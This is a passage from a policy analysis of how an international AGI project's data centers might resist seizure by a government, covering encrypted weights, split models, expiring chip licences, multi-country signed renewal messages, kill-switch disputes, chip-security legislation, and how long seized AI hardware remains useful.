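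| Running in sealed hardware that answers approved users | Only with an approved user's help, or by defeating the hardware | Only by defeating the hardware |
| Left readable in an old backup | Yes, given suitable chips | Yes |

### What could narrow the gap

Homomorphic encryption would let the chips run the model without readable weights, because arithmetic on the encrypted numbers produces an encrypted version of the correct answer. A party that seized the hardware could run the model, but it would get only encrypted answers and would need the founders to decrypt them. The founders would have to be careful about what they decrypted, because the same key decrypts the weights, and the seizing party could send them a piece of the encrypted weights disguised as an answer.

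The main obstacle is that the technique slows computation. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed. Estimates of the slowdown have ranged from about a thousandfold to a millionfold, depending on the task and the equipment. Even a thousandfold slowdown would reduce Abilene's computing power from the equivalent of a million H100 chips to that of a thousand. Special-purpose chips may reduce the slowdown, but it would have to shrink enormously before a project racing to build AGI accepted it.

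Splitting one model across several sites would be much cheaper. The first half of its layers could run in Texas and the second half in the Netherlands, with only intermediate results sent between them. Whoever seized the Texas site would have half a model, which would be useless until someone trained a replacement for the other half.

This design makes the model slower. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. The sites are about 8,000 kilometers apart, and light in a glass fiber covers that distance in about 40 milliseconds. A round trip takes 80 milliseconds, so the model could write at most about 12 tokens a second in a single conversation. For a task that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the signal delays alone would add up to over two hours. The chips could serve other users during those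 delays, so total output might not fall much.

The political drawback may be greater, because the Dutch government could stop the model at any time by shutting down its half. The United States would probably resist this as it would resist a kill switch.

Erasing keys on intrusion is the most practical of these measures, and the closest to Wiesner's self-destroying weapon. Banks already store their most important keys in devices that wipe themselves if someone opens or drills into them. The same sensors around AI chips would also have to trigger a memory wipe, because the weights in memory are readable even after the key is erased. Erasing a key by mistake would do less harm than destroying a warhead by mistake, because six founders could supply the key again.

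False alarms would be frequent, though. If a site had 10,000 racks and each gave one false alarm every ten years, the site would have almost three a day. The operator could tolerate this if each alarm wiped only one rack. An alarm that wiped the whole site would tempt saboteurs, and the operator would soon want a way to turn it off. A government planning a seizure could then order the operator to turn it off first and call this maintenance.

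A seizing party could also leave the racks alone, keep the staff at work, and send its requests through the company's usual systems. No sensor would detect an intrusion, and the model would keep answering. To prevent this, the machines would have to stop automatically unless the founders regularly renewed permission to run them.

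## Remote disablement and expiring licences

Remote disablement means switching equipment off, or reducing what it can do, without physical access to it. It takes two forms: outsiders send a command to disable the machine, or the machine stops automatically when its permission runs out. If a seizing party cuts the data center's network cables, the command can't reach the machine, but the machine can't renew its permission either, so it stops when that permission expires.

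Suppose MacAskill's smaller founders can shut down the Texas site by sending it a "stop" message. If soldiers cut the cables first, the message never arrives and the machines keep running. If the machines instead need regular "continue" messages to run, cutting the cables makes them stop when the last one they received expires. Engineers call this a deadman's switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prefers it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded and disconnected from the internet.

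An expiring licence applies the same idea to a chip. It is a cryptographic permission that lets the chip work for a set time or amount of computation, after which someone must renew it. Other failures also have opposite effects on the two systems.

| Event | Switch that needs a "stop" message | Licence that needs a "continue" message |
|---|---|---|
| The seizing party cuts the cables | The machines keep running | The machines stop at expiry |
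| The key holders do nothing | The machines keep running | The machines stop at expiry |
| The key holders lose their keys | Nobody can stop the machines | The machines stop for good |
| A thief steals the keys | The thief can stop the machines | The thief can keep them running |

### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a farm equipment dealership and sent some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. Fylyppov and Lister report in CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the thieves then found they could not use any of them because of a remote lock. Farm Equipment puts the total at 27 machines worth almost $5 million, including two combine harvesters, a tractor and a planter.

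CNN relied on an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. Better evidence comes from DW, which reports that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, described the thefts in several Facebook posts. The Swedish manufacturer Väderstad commented on the posts that a remote lock had stopped the machines from working. The theft and the lock therefore have named sources, but the scene in Chechnya depends on CNN's businessman. It is also unclear who sent the command. LADbible (2022) credits John Deere, while The Drive notes that the reports do not identify the sender.

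The lock kept the thieves from using the machines, at least at first, but it did not return them to the dealer. CNN's source said the soldiers were trying to crack it, and a locked harvester is still worth something for parts. The owners could follow the machines by GPS as far as a village near Grozny, so the thieves had left their communications working. An army that expected a remote lock could have removed the antennas before anyone sent the command.

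### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

In a May 2024 article republished by TechCentral, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had ways to disable extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines if China invaded Taiwan. These machines print the smallest transistors on advanced chips. ASML is their only manufacturer, and its largest customer for them is TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

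All the details of the switch come from anonymous sources. They said ASML could force a shutdown remotely, through the connection it uses for servicing and updates, and had reassured the Dutch government that it could do so. They also said the Dutch had simulated an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

The only person quoted by name is Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". He did not mention a switch, and the factory's need for foreign materials and parts would be enough to explain his remark.

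If the anonymous account is right, ASML's switch works only if it receives a "stop" message, which an invader could block by cutting Taiwan's communications in the first hours of an invasion. ASML or TSMC would have to send the message before then, possibly on ambiguous warnings, and could do enormous damage to the world's chip supply if no invasion followed. The same sources said that EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so blocking the message would not help the invader for long.

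### Designs for locking AI chips

Nvidia says its processors have no kill switch, so the schemes for locking AI chips are mainly proposals. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the general approach, offline licensing. A high-performance chip would work only with a valid licence, which someone could bring to it on a storage device if the site had no network connection. They suggest governments might want this for less trusted buyers, or if AI became more dangerous. The lock would have to withstand tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, and the paper treats this as an unsolved research problem.

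A firmware switch would be the fastest version to introduce. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The switch would check for a licence using security hardware that chips already contain. A skilled laboratory might need to defeat only one component, a weakness Petrie acknowledges in his own earlier proposal.

His 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

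1. The block generates a nonce, a random number it will use only once, and sends it to whoever has the power to authorize use.
2. If the authorizer agrees, it signs the nonce with its private key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its wiring, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

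The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A government trying to dislodge a faction from a data center could therefore cut the power briefly, and every chip that lost power would need a new licence.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The large number of blocks is the main defense against physical attack. If a laboratory could bypass a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, its chance of bypassing all 10,000 would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but an attacker who found a design flaw shared by every block could bypass them all.

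Such a flaw could appear in the cryptography, and nobody could update an algorithm fixed in the wiring. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. This block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years an eavesdropper might know half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities at one guess per second would take about a year.

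*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the security blocks with two other designs. One adapts the counters that H100s already use to record their operations. The other puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip.

| Design | Readiness | Main cost | Attacker it is suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware switch | Could use existing security hardware | Little or no extra circuitry | Owners and smugglers without a specialist laboratory |
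| Adapted counters | Counters exist, but the lock does not | The lowest, since it adapts existing circuits | Companies that mostly cooperate |
| Guarantee processor | No working prototype | An unknown loss of speed | Skilled physical attackers, though it is a single point of failure |
| Security blocks | No working prototype | About 0.5% of the chip's area | A covert $1 billion project, and ideally a state |

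Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. If the work had begun in December 2026, chips with these controls would have become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by which time MacAskill's project might well have built AGI.

A seizure is also harder to defend against than the threats these designs mainly address. Petrie treats a state openly trying to unlock chips in its possession as the "ambitious" case, and secret use by a non-state group as the primary one. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. Revealing tampering would help against a government that wanted to appear to be keeping an agreement, but not against one that had openly seized the hardware.

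### How much computation a licence leaves behind

Even a lock that nobody can break gives the seizing party whatever remains of the current licence. Let *C* be the site's computing speed, *T* the length of a licence and *D* the time the key holders take to notice the seizure and stop renewing. In the worst case a renewal goes through just before they stop, so the seizing party gets

*C* × (*D* + *T*)

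Abilene has the equivalent of about a million H100s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run might achieve 40% of that, so the whole site would perform 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a total Abilene could reach in about seven hours.

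| Licence length | Most computation if renewals stop at once | Most computation if stopping them takes three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14 × 10²⁵ | 11 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 14 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 week | 24 × 10²⁵ | 35 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 104 × 10²⁵ | 114 × 10²⁵ |

Shortening the licence helps much less if the key holders are slow to decide. Replacing one-day licences with one-hour ones cuts the longest time seized hardware could keep running by 96% if renewals stop at once, but only by about a quarter if ministers need three days to agree. The founders could avoid this delay by requiring a fresh vote for each renewal, but hourly votes are impossible. They could instead set their servers to stop renewing licences if inspectors at the site missed a scheduled report.

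The seizing party would also need prepared data and tested software to train a good new model before expiry, so these totals alone do not show that it could. Running a finished model is much easier. If each token took a trillion operations and the chips ran at a tenth of their training efficiency, one hour would still be enough for about 140 billion tokens. The seizing party could also copy any readable weights before expiry and run them later on chips with no lock.

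A licence that expires after a set time needs a clock that the seizing party can't tamper with. Petrie's blocks avoid the need for a clock by counting operations, but the seizing party can then ration those operations. With one day's allowance for the whole site, it could run the machines at 1% of capacity for 100 days, as long as the power stayed on.

### Bostrom's signed messages

Bostrom applies the deadman's switch to whole data centers. Each of *M* countries would have a cryptographic key and periodically send a signed message to the American sites, which would run only as long as at least *N* of these messages arrived. The purpose is to let foreign countries resist an American nationalization without giving any one of them a veto.

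Stopping the sites takes *M* − *N* + 1 countries. With *M* = 9 and *N* = 4, six countries must withhold their messages, because if only five do, four messages still arrive and the sites keep running. This fits Bostrom's example, in which any two thirds of the countries can halt the data centers until they are satisfied that the United States is respecting their contractual rights.

The seizing party therefore needs to win over only four countries, or three if the United States holds one of the nine keys itself. Raising *N* makes this harder but increases the risk of an accidental shutdown. To compare the two risks, suppose all the keys are abroad, each country has a one-in-three chance of giving in to American pressure, and each country's server has a 1% chance of failing on a given day.

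| Messages required (*N*) | Countries needed to stop the sites | Chance that enough countries give in to keep the sites running | Chance that enough servers fail on a given day to stop the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 35% | 1 in 12 billion |
| 6 | 4 | 4% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.1% | 1 in 290 |

On these figures, requiring six messages is much better than requiring four, since accidents remain very rare and the seizing party's chance of success falls from about a third to 4%. But the model treats the nine countries as independent, when allies facing the same threat are likely to give in together and a faulty update could stop every server at once. A higher *N* also lets a smaller group halt American data centers for reasons unrelated to a seizure, which would make the United States less likely to accept it.

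Bostrom leaves open which part of a data center would check the messages. If a single server checked them and controlled power to the racks, the seizing party's engineers could disconnect the server and wire around it. To survive this, the check would need to be inside the chips, and even there the seizing party could attack it in several ways.

The most direct way around a lock is to use other chips. At Abilene that would mean replacing the most expensive part of the site, but if the United States already controlled other data centers with unlocked chips, it could copy the weights and run the model there instead. A lock on the AGI company's own machines therefore protects the weights only if they cannot leave those machines in readable form. While locked chips were still spreading, there would also be many unlocked ones to seize or buy.

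As with attestation, altered firmware is a greater danger when the home state seizes the hardware. Chips generally accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it, and the US government might be able to make Nvidia sign a version without the licence check. Petrie's blocks are safer because their keys are part of the wiring. The foreign countries would still have to trust that the manufacturer had built the blocks correctly or, as he recommends, dismantle and photograph a sample of chips from each batch.

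The operator might also stockpile permission before a planned seizure. If the signed messages had no date or nonce, anyone could record a few and replay them forever. Nonces prevent this by tying each licence to one request. But an operator could still make many requests in quick succession and build up a large allowance, unless the designers capped the allowance or the authorizers limited how many licences they issued. An allowance stored in Petrie's blocks would at least be lost when the power went off.

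Finally, the United States could threaten the key holders, as it could with split keys. A government that wants to resist only has to stop sending messages, but it must keep refusing for as long as the pressure lasts. If six governments destroyed their keys to escape the pressure, they would permanently disable the data centers, and the United States might treat that as an attack on its infrastructure. With *N* = 4, enough countries may also prefer sharing in the profits of a seized project to having nobody run it.

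### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia has publicly opposed such controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He listed CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses Nvidia chips. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, he warned that built-in controls would create security risks, undermine trust in American technology and harm the economy. Nvidia prefers software features that the customer controls.

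Reber compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s, which would have given officials a way to read its users' messages. The comparison fits a hidden switch under one party's control, but it is weaker for a licence whose design is public and whose keys several countries hold. A chip with Petrie's main type of block contains only a public key, so a thief who dismantled one would find nothing that could be used to forge a licence. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could require the lock on those chips alone and leave hospitals' scanners unaffected.

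Even if the rule covers only data centers, an accidental or malicious shutdown could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on AI services running there. A hacker who blocked renewals could stop an entire site. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, backup keys in several places, and emergency delivery by satellite or storage device. But longer licences would also let whoever seized the hardware run it for longer. At Abilene, each extra day would allow up to 3.5 × 10²⁵ more operations.

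Sharing the keys makes abuse harder but cannot rule it out. If the United States alone held them, it could switch off an ally's data centers during a trade dispute, and its treatment of foreign users in the Fable 5 suspension suggests allies should take this possibility seriously. If nine countries held them under Bostrom's two-thirds rule, six could use them to demand a larger share of the profits and claim to be defending their contractual rights. The United States would have to trust those countries not to do this, much as they would have to trust the United States not to seize the site.

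China's reaction to Nvidia's chips shows that suspicion alone can threaten sales. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), Reber's post followed a summons from the regulator. Nvidia denied the accusation, but China had some reason to worry about future chips, because a US lawmaker had recently proposed location checks and restrictions that could keep a chip from starting.

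O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable controls could instead increase sales, by letting companies sell chips to countries that might otherwise face export bans. This is plausible for a Gulf state that badly wants American hardware and has few alternatives. China has its own chip industry and would have more reason to refuse chips with such controls. The lost-sales objection matters less for a project like MacAskill's, which would lock chips it had bought for its own use.

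### Chip-security law in late 2026

Congress has so far concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits could meet this requirement, but Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

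The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

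On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors would have to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data center processors and produces records for government audits. It locates chips partly by measuring communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that a chip is near the server that contacted it.

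Nvidia's location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using a chip. It depends on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest generations support, and a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Nvidia has not announced when the verification requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

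Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval Congress needed before adding them to the annual defense bill. The package also includes an 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class processors to China and a rule requiring ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines there. By 5 December the measures were close to passage but not yet law.

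Location tracking would do little against a seizure, because the data center would not move and its chips would still pass every location check. The Chip Security Act also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not apply to Abilene or to the American half of MacAskill's project. Congress could later add a power to disable chips remotely, but it would probably give that power to the Commerce Department. This would strengthen the United States against a Gulf state that seized an American company's hardware, but it would give the smaller founders no more protection against the United States.

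## How long seized AI hardware stays useful

Today's AI chips have no expiring licence, so a party that seized a data center now could keep using its chips until they broke or newer machines far outperformed them. Chips fail constantly, but a site can lose them for years and still run powerful models. Newer machines are the bigger problem, because the leading AI companies multiply their computing power every year.

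### What a seized cluster needs

The times below are rough estimates for a site with about 100,000 chips, assuming the owner and its suppliers stop cooperating on the day of the seizure.

| Need | When its absence starts to hurt | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, or within days if there are generators | Usually only the local grid |
| Cooling | Minutes after the pumps stop, or months for routine parts | Many industrial firms |
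| Cluster software | At once, if the owner runs it from elsewhere | Open-source projects, after weeks of work |
| Specialists | Days for large training runs, weeks for running models | Ordinary data centers and rival AI companies |
| Optical parts and cables | Weeks | Several makers, including large ones in China |
| Spare chips | Weeks for training on the whole site, years for running models | Smugglers, or other machines on the site |
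| Drivers and firmware | When a serious bug appears | Usually only the manufacturer |

The control plane is the program that assigns work to the machines and enforces access rules. S&P Global, a research and ratings company, describes it as the most important part for controlling a data center and notes that the provider runs it in large commercial clouds. The provider or its government can also suspend software licences. A host state that seized such a site might find the machines idle on the first day. It could reinstall them with Linux and Kubernetes, free programs that any competent team can run, but this would erase whatever was in the machines' memory, so it would have to copy the weights first if it wanted the owner's model.

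Drivers, the software that lets an operating system use a chip, keep working without their maker, but some faults need a fix from the maker. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a firmware bug in one of Meta's clusters made storage drives refuse to save new data. New chips are especially dependent on updates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, reports that some standard training software at first failed on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips because it did not yet support them. A seizing party might therefore have less trouble with chips that had been on the market for a year or two.

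Cooling limits where seized chips can go. Older data centers must be rebuilt to house liquid-cooled AI racks, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Cooling failures are less of a problem, causing only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and his colleagues list for a training run on about 32,000 chips.

### How often the hardware fails

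That run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight chips, the cluster had about nine interruptions a day, and the list covers about 74 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 214 of the interruptions, equivalent to about 3% of the chips in a year. The share that broke permanently was probably lower, because a reset clears many faults.

SpaceDaily cites an older, higher annual failure rate of 9% from Meta's work on its Llama model. Meta's engineers credit the improvement since then partly to removing malfunctioning chips aggressively, so the rate might rise again under less experienced operators. Lablup's cluster had 17 failures among 63 machines in 55 days, about twice the interruption rate of Meta's cluster, though the two counts use different definitions.

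The highest estimate comes from *ReviveMoE* (2026), which reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If 2–5% of machines failed each month and nobody could repair them, a site would lose 22–46% of them in the first year. A seizing party should do better, because it can combine the working parts of broken machines, as Iran did with its F-14s.

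Network links fail too, but a modest store of spare optical parts could last for months. Alibaba measured a monthly failure rate of 0.057% for such links, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, 100,000 links would have about two failures a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first link failure in under half an hour, but this assumes a hypothetical average lifetime of five years per link. With 100,000 links, that lifetime would mean about 55 failures a day.

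Hardware failures disrupt training far more than they disrupt running a finished model. A broken server stops only the copies of the model that use it. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, so one failure stops everything until the system restarts from its last saved state. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and need ten minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. Meta's new method raises this to 80% by letting most of the cluster continue while one part restarts. A seizing party that didn't know how to do this would get only slightly more than half as much training out of the same machines.

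The hardest fault to detect is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from bad numbers to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. A team without such engineers might train for weeks before noticing that its model was damaged.

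Newcomers can learn to run a cluster reliably, however. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese phone maker Vivo, describes a cluster of thousands of chips that had high failure rates at first. The company achieved 99% effective training uptime by testing machines before each run and leaving out those with a history of faults. This probably works because faults are concentrated in a few machines. At Lablup, three of 63 machines accounted for more than half of the occasions when operators had to leave a machine out.

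A seizing party could also set aside some of the site's chips as spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois over two and a half years and projects that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. Setting aside that share of a 100,000-chip site would leave 80,000 to 95,000 chips for work, a loss the seizing party could bear because it paid nothing for the chips.

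### How long the chips last

SpaceDaily reports that critics of the AI boom put the realistic life of the chips at two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's usual estimate of four to six. The dispute is mostly about accounting. An owner may retire a working chip because a newer one earns more from the same electricity, but a seizing party that cannot buy newer chips doesn't have that reason to retire the ones it holds.

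Evidence on physical lifetimes favors the longer estimates. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traces the claim that heavily used chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google architect quoted on social media. He counters it with statements from two companies. Google said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. More than 95% of the best-cooled chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, survived for three years.

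All these machines had support from their manufacturers, and newer chips may be less durable. In a study mainly of A100s and a related model, Cui and his colleagues found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip. But memory faults were the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's more recent run, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as A100s. For a site without outside support, a loss of 10% a year seems a reasonable guess, somewhat above Meta's figures and well below IBM's.

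### Absolute and relative value

The absolute value of seized hardware is what it can do, and its relative value is how that compares with the leading clusters of the day. If 10% of the chips fail each year and nobody repairs them, 0.9³, or 73%, still work after three years. If the leading clusters triple in size every year, they will be 27 times as large by then, and the seized site's relative value will have fallen to 0.73 ÷ 27, or 2.7%, of what it was at the start.

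Tripling each year may be a slightly low estimate. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect measure of the size of the largest cluster because it includes the cost of serving customers and because each dollar tends to buy more computing each year.

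| Time since the seizure | Chips still working | Share of frontier scale if leaders triple yearly | Share if they quadruple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 55% | 47% |
| 1 year | 90% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 years | 81% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 years | 73% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The two share columns take the site's position on the day of the seizure as 100%. Repairs would hardly change the later figures. With annual tripling, the share after three years would be 3.7% if every chip still worked, instead of 2.7%. An embargo on spare parts therefore matters much less to the site's relative value than an embargo on new chips.

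Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay at the frontier, meaning they are still used to train one of the ten largest models of the time. For the five recent designs it studied, the median was 3.9 years after release and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. A seized cluster would fall behind the frontier sooner. Companies can keep an older design competitive by using more of the chips, but the seizing party can't add chips and will lose some over time.

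Rental prices show that older chips can keep a high absolute value. In CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argued that newer chips would soon make the H100 uneconomical to run. Its rental price had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10. Demand for AI then rose quickly, and by spring 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that this had pushed H100 rental prices up 40%. Kshirsagar also pointed out that a buyer of used chips needs power, cooling, networking and expertise. A party that seizes a whole data center gets all of these except the expertise.

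The site's capacity to run a finished model declines only as fast as its chips fail. At a trillion operations per token and a tenth of training efficiency, as assumed earlier for Abilene, 100,000 H100s can produce 4 million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second. Three years later, the surviving chips could still run about 29,000 agents. That might be enough for a police force that wanted to read a country's messages, even if the leading companies were by then running millions of better agents.

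### Better algorithms on the same chips

Research also makes old chips more useful, because new training methods need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They combine the results of many tests into one capability score, *C*, and relate it to the number of training operations, *F*:

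*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same score with *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*) times fewer operations. The central estimates are 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, so the number of operations needed falls about sixfold a year.

Their estimate of *k* is very uncertain. It rests on three families of Llama models, across which the annual gain ranges from nothing to fiftyfold. They also assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. A seized site would miss part of the gain if the best new methods suited only clusters far larger than its own.

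Suppose the sixfold estimate is right and the seizing party learns every new method. After three years, its surviving chips could do 0.73 × 6³, or about 157, times as much useful training as the whole site could on the first day. Its share of frontier scale would still be 2.7%, since the leaders would be using the same methods. If it learned them a year late, its effective share would be about 0.45%. Algorithmic progress therefore helps a seizing party that wants a fixed ability, such as being able to design a particular weapon, much more than one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

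One site may already be able to supply the computation needed to train a frontier model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on how the company's training had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

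A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. It would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the 40% figure doesn't account for time lost to failures, the run would take about 36 days with Meta's new method and 66 days without it. Abilene, with ten times as many H100 equivalents, could in principle do the same work in three days.

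Anthropic's strongest models may need more. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the company said "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could be exceptions. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ operations possible for Fable 5.0, which would take the 100,000 chips about three months even without interruptions.

### Data, methods and researchers

A month of computing would produce a frontier model only if the seizing party already knew what to run. The party would need trillions of words of carefully filtered text and large collections of tasks for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises problems and learns from its successes. Some of this material might be on the site's disks, but if the owner stored it elsewhere, the seizing party would have to collect its own, which could take much longer than the training run.

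The best methods are trade secrets, and companies guard them closely. For example, when METR, an organization that tests AI systems, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who seized the hardware could find much of the current method in the company's training code, but would not get later improvements.

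To keep improving, it would need researchers as well as chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *R*⁰·⁴⁵

where *L* is research labor and *R* is the computing power available for experiments. If a seizing party took half of a company's experimental computing power but could muster only a tenth of its research labor, it would progress at about 21% of the company's speed. Labor can come from AI as well as people. If the seized model raised the figure for labor from a tenth to a half, progress would rise to 50%. The exponents are assumptions, but they fit the ordinary observation that researchers need machines on which to test their ideas.

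A seizing party with a readable copy of a good model could also skip the first and largest stage of training. According to Radar Digital, that stage produced nearly identical results for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning. Encrypting the weights would therefore deny the seizing party both the existing model and a starting point for new ones.

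### Open-weight models

Encryption cannot stop a seizing party from using a model that anyone may download. Many developers publish their models' weights, and S&P Global notes that such models offer an alternative to private AI companies' online services. The seizing party could choose one in advance, bring it on a disk and start using it as soon as the cluster software worked.

A published model would be less capable than the owner's, but the best published models are now only months behind the leading private ones. The difference may not matter much for office work, programming or surveillance. Protecting the owner's weights would then deny the seizing party only the extra capability of the owner's model. That party could also use the seized chips to run more copies of the published model than a smaller rival could, and to train that model further on its own data.

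However, an open model gives no exclusive advantage, since every other government can download it too. If the United States seized the data centers of MacAskill's project but could not read the project's weights, it could still run an open model on the hardware, but it would not gain the sole control that the smaller founders fear. The danger would grow again if the United States had enough computing power and expertise to train the open model beyond what others had.

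### Chinese laboratories under chip restrictions

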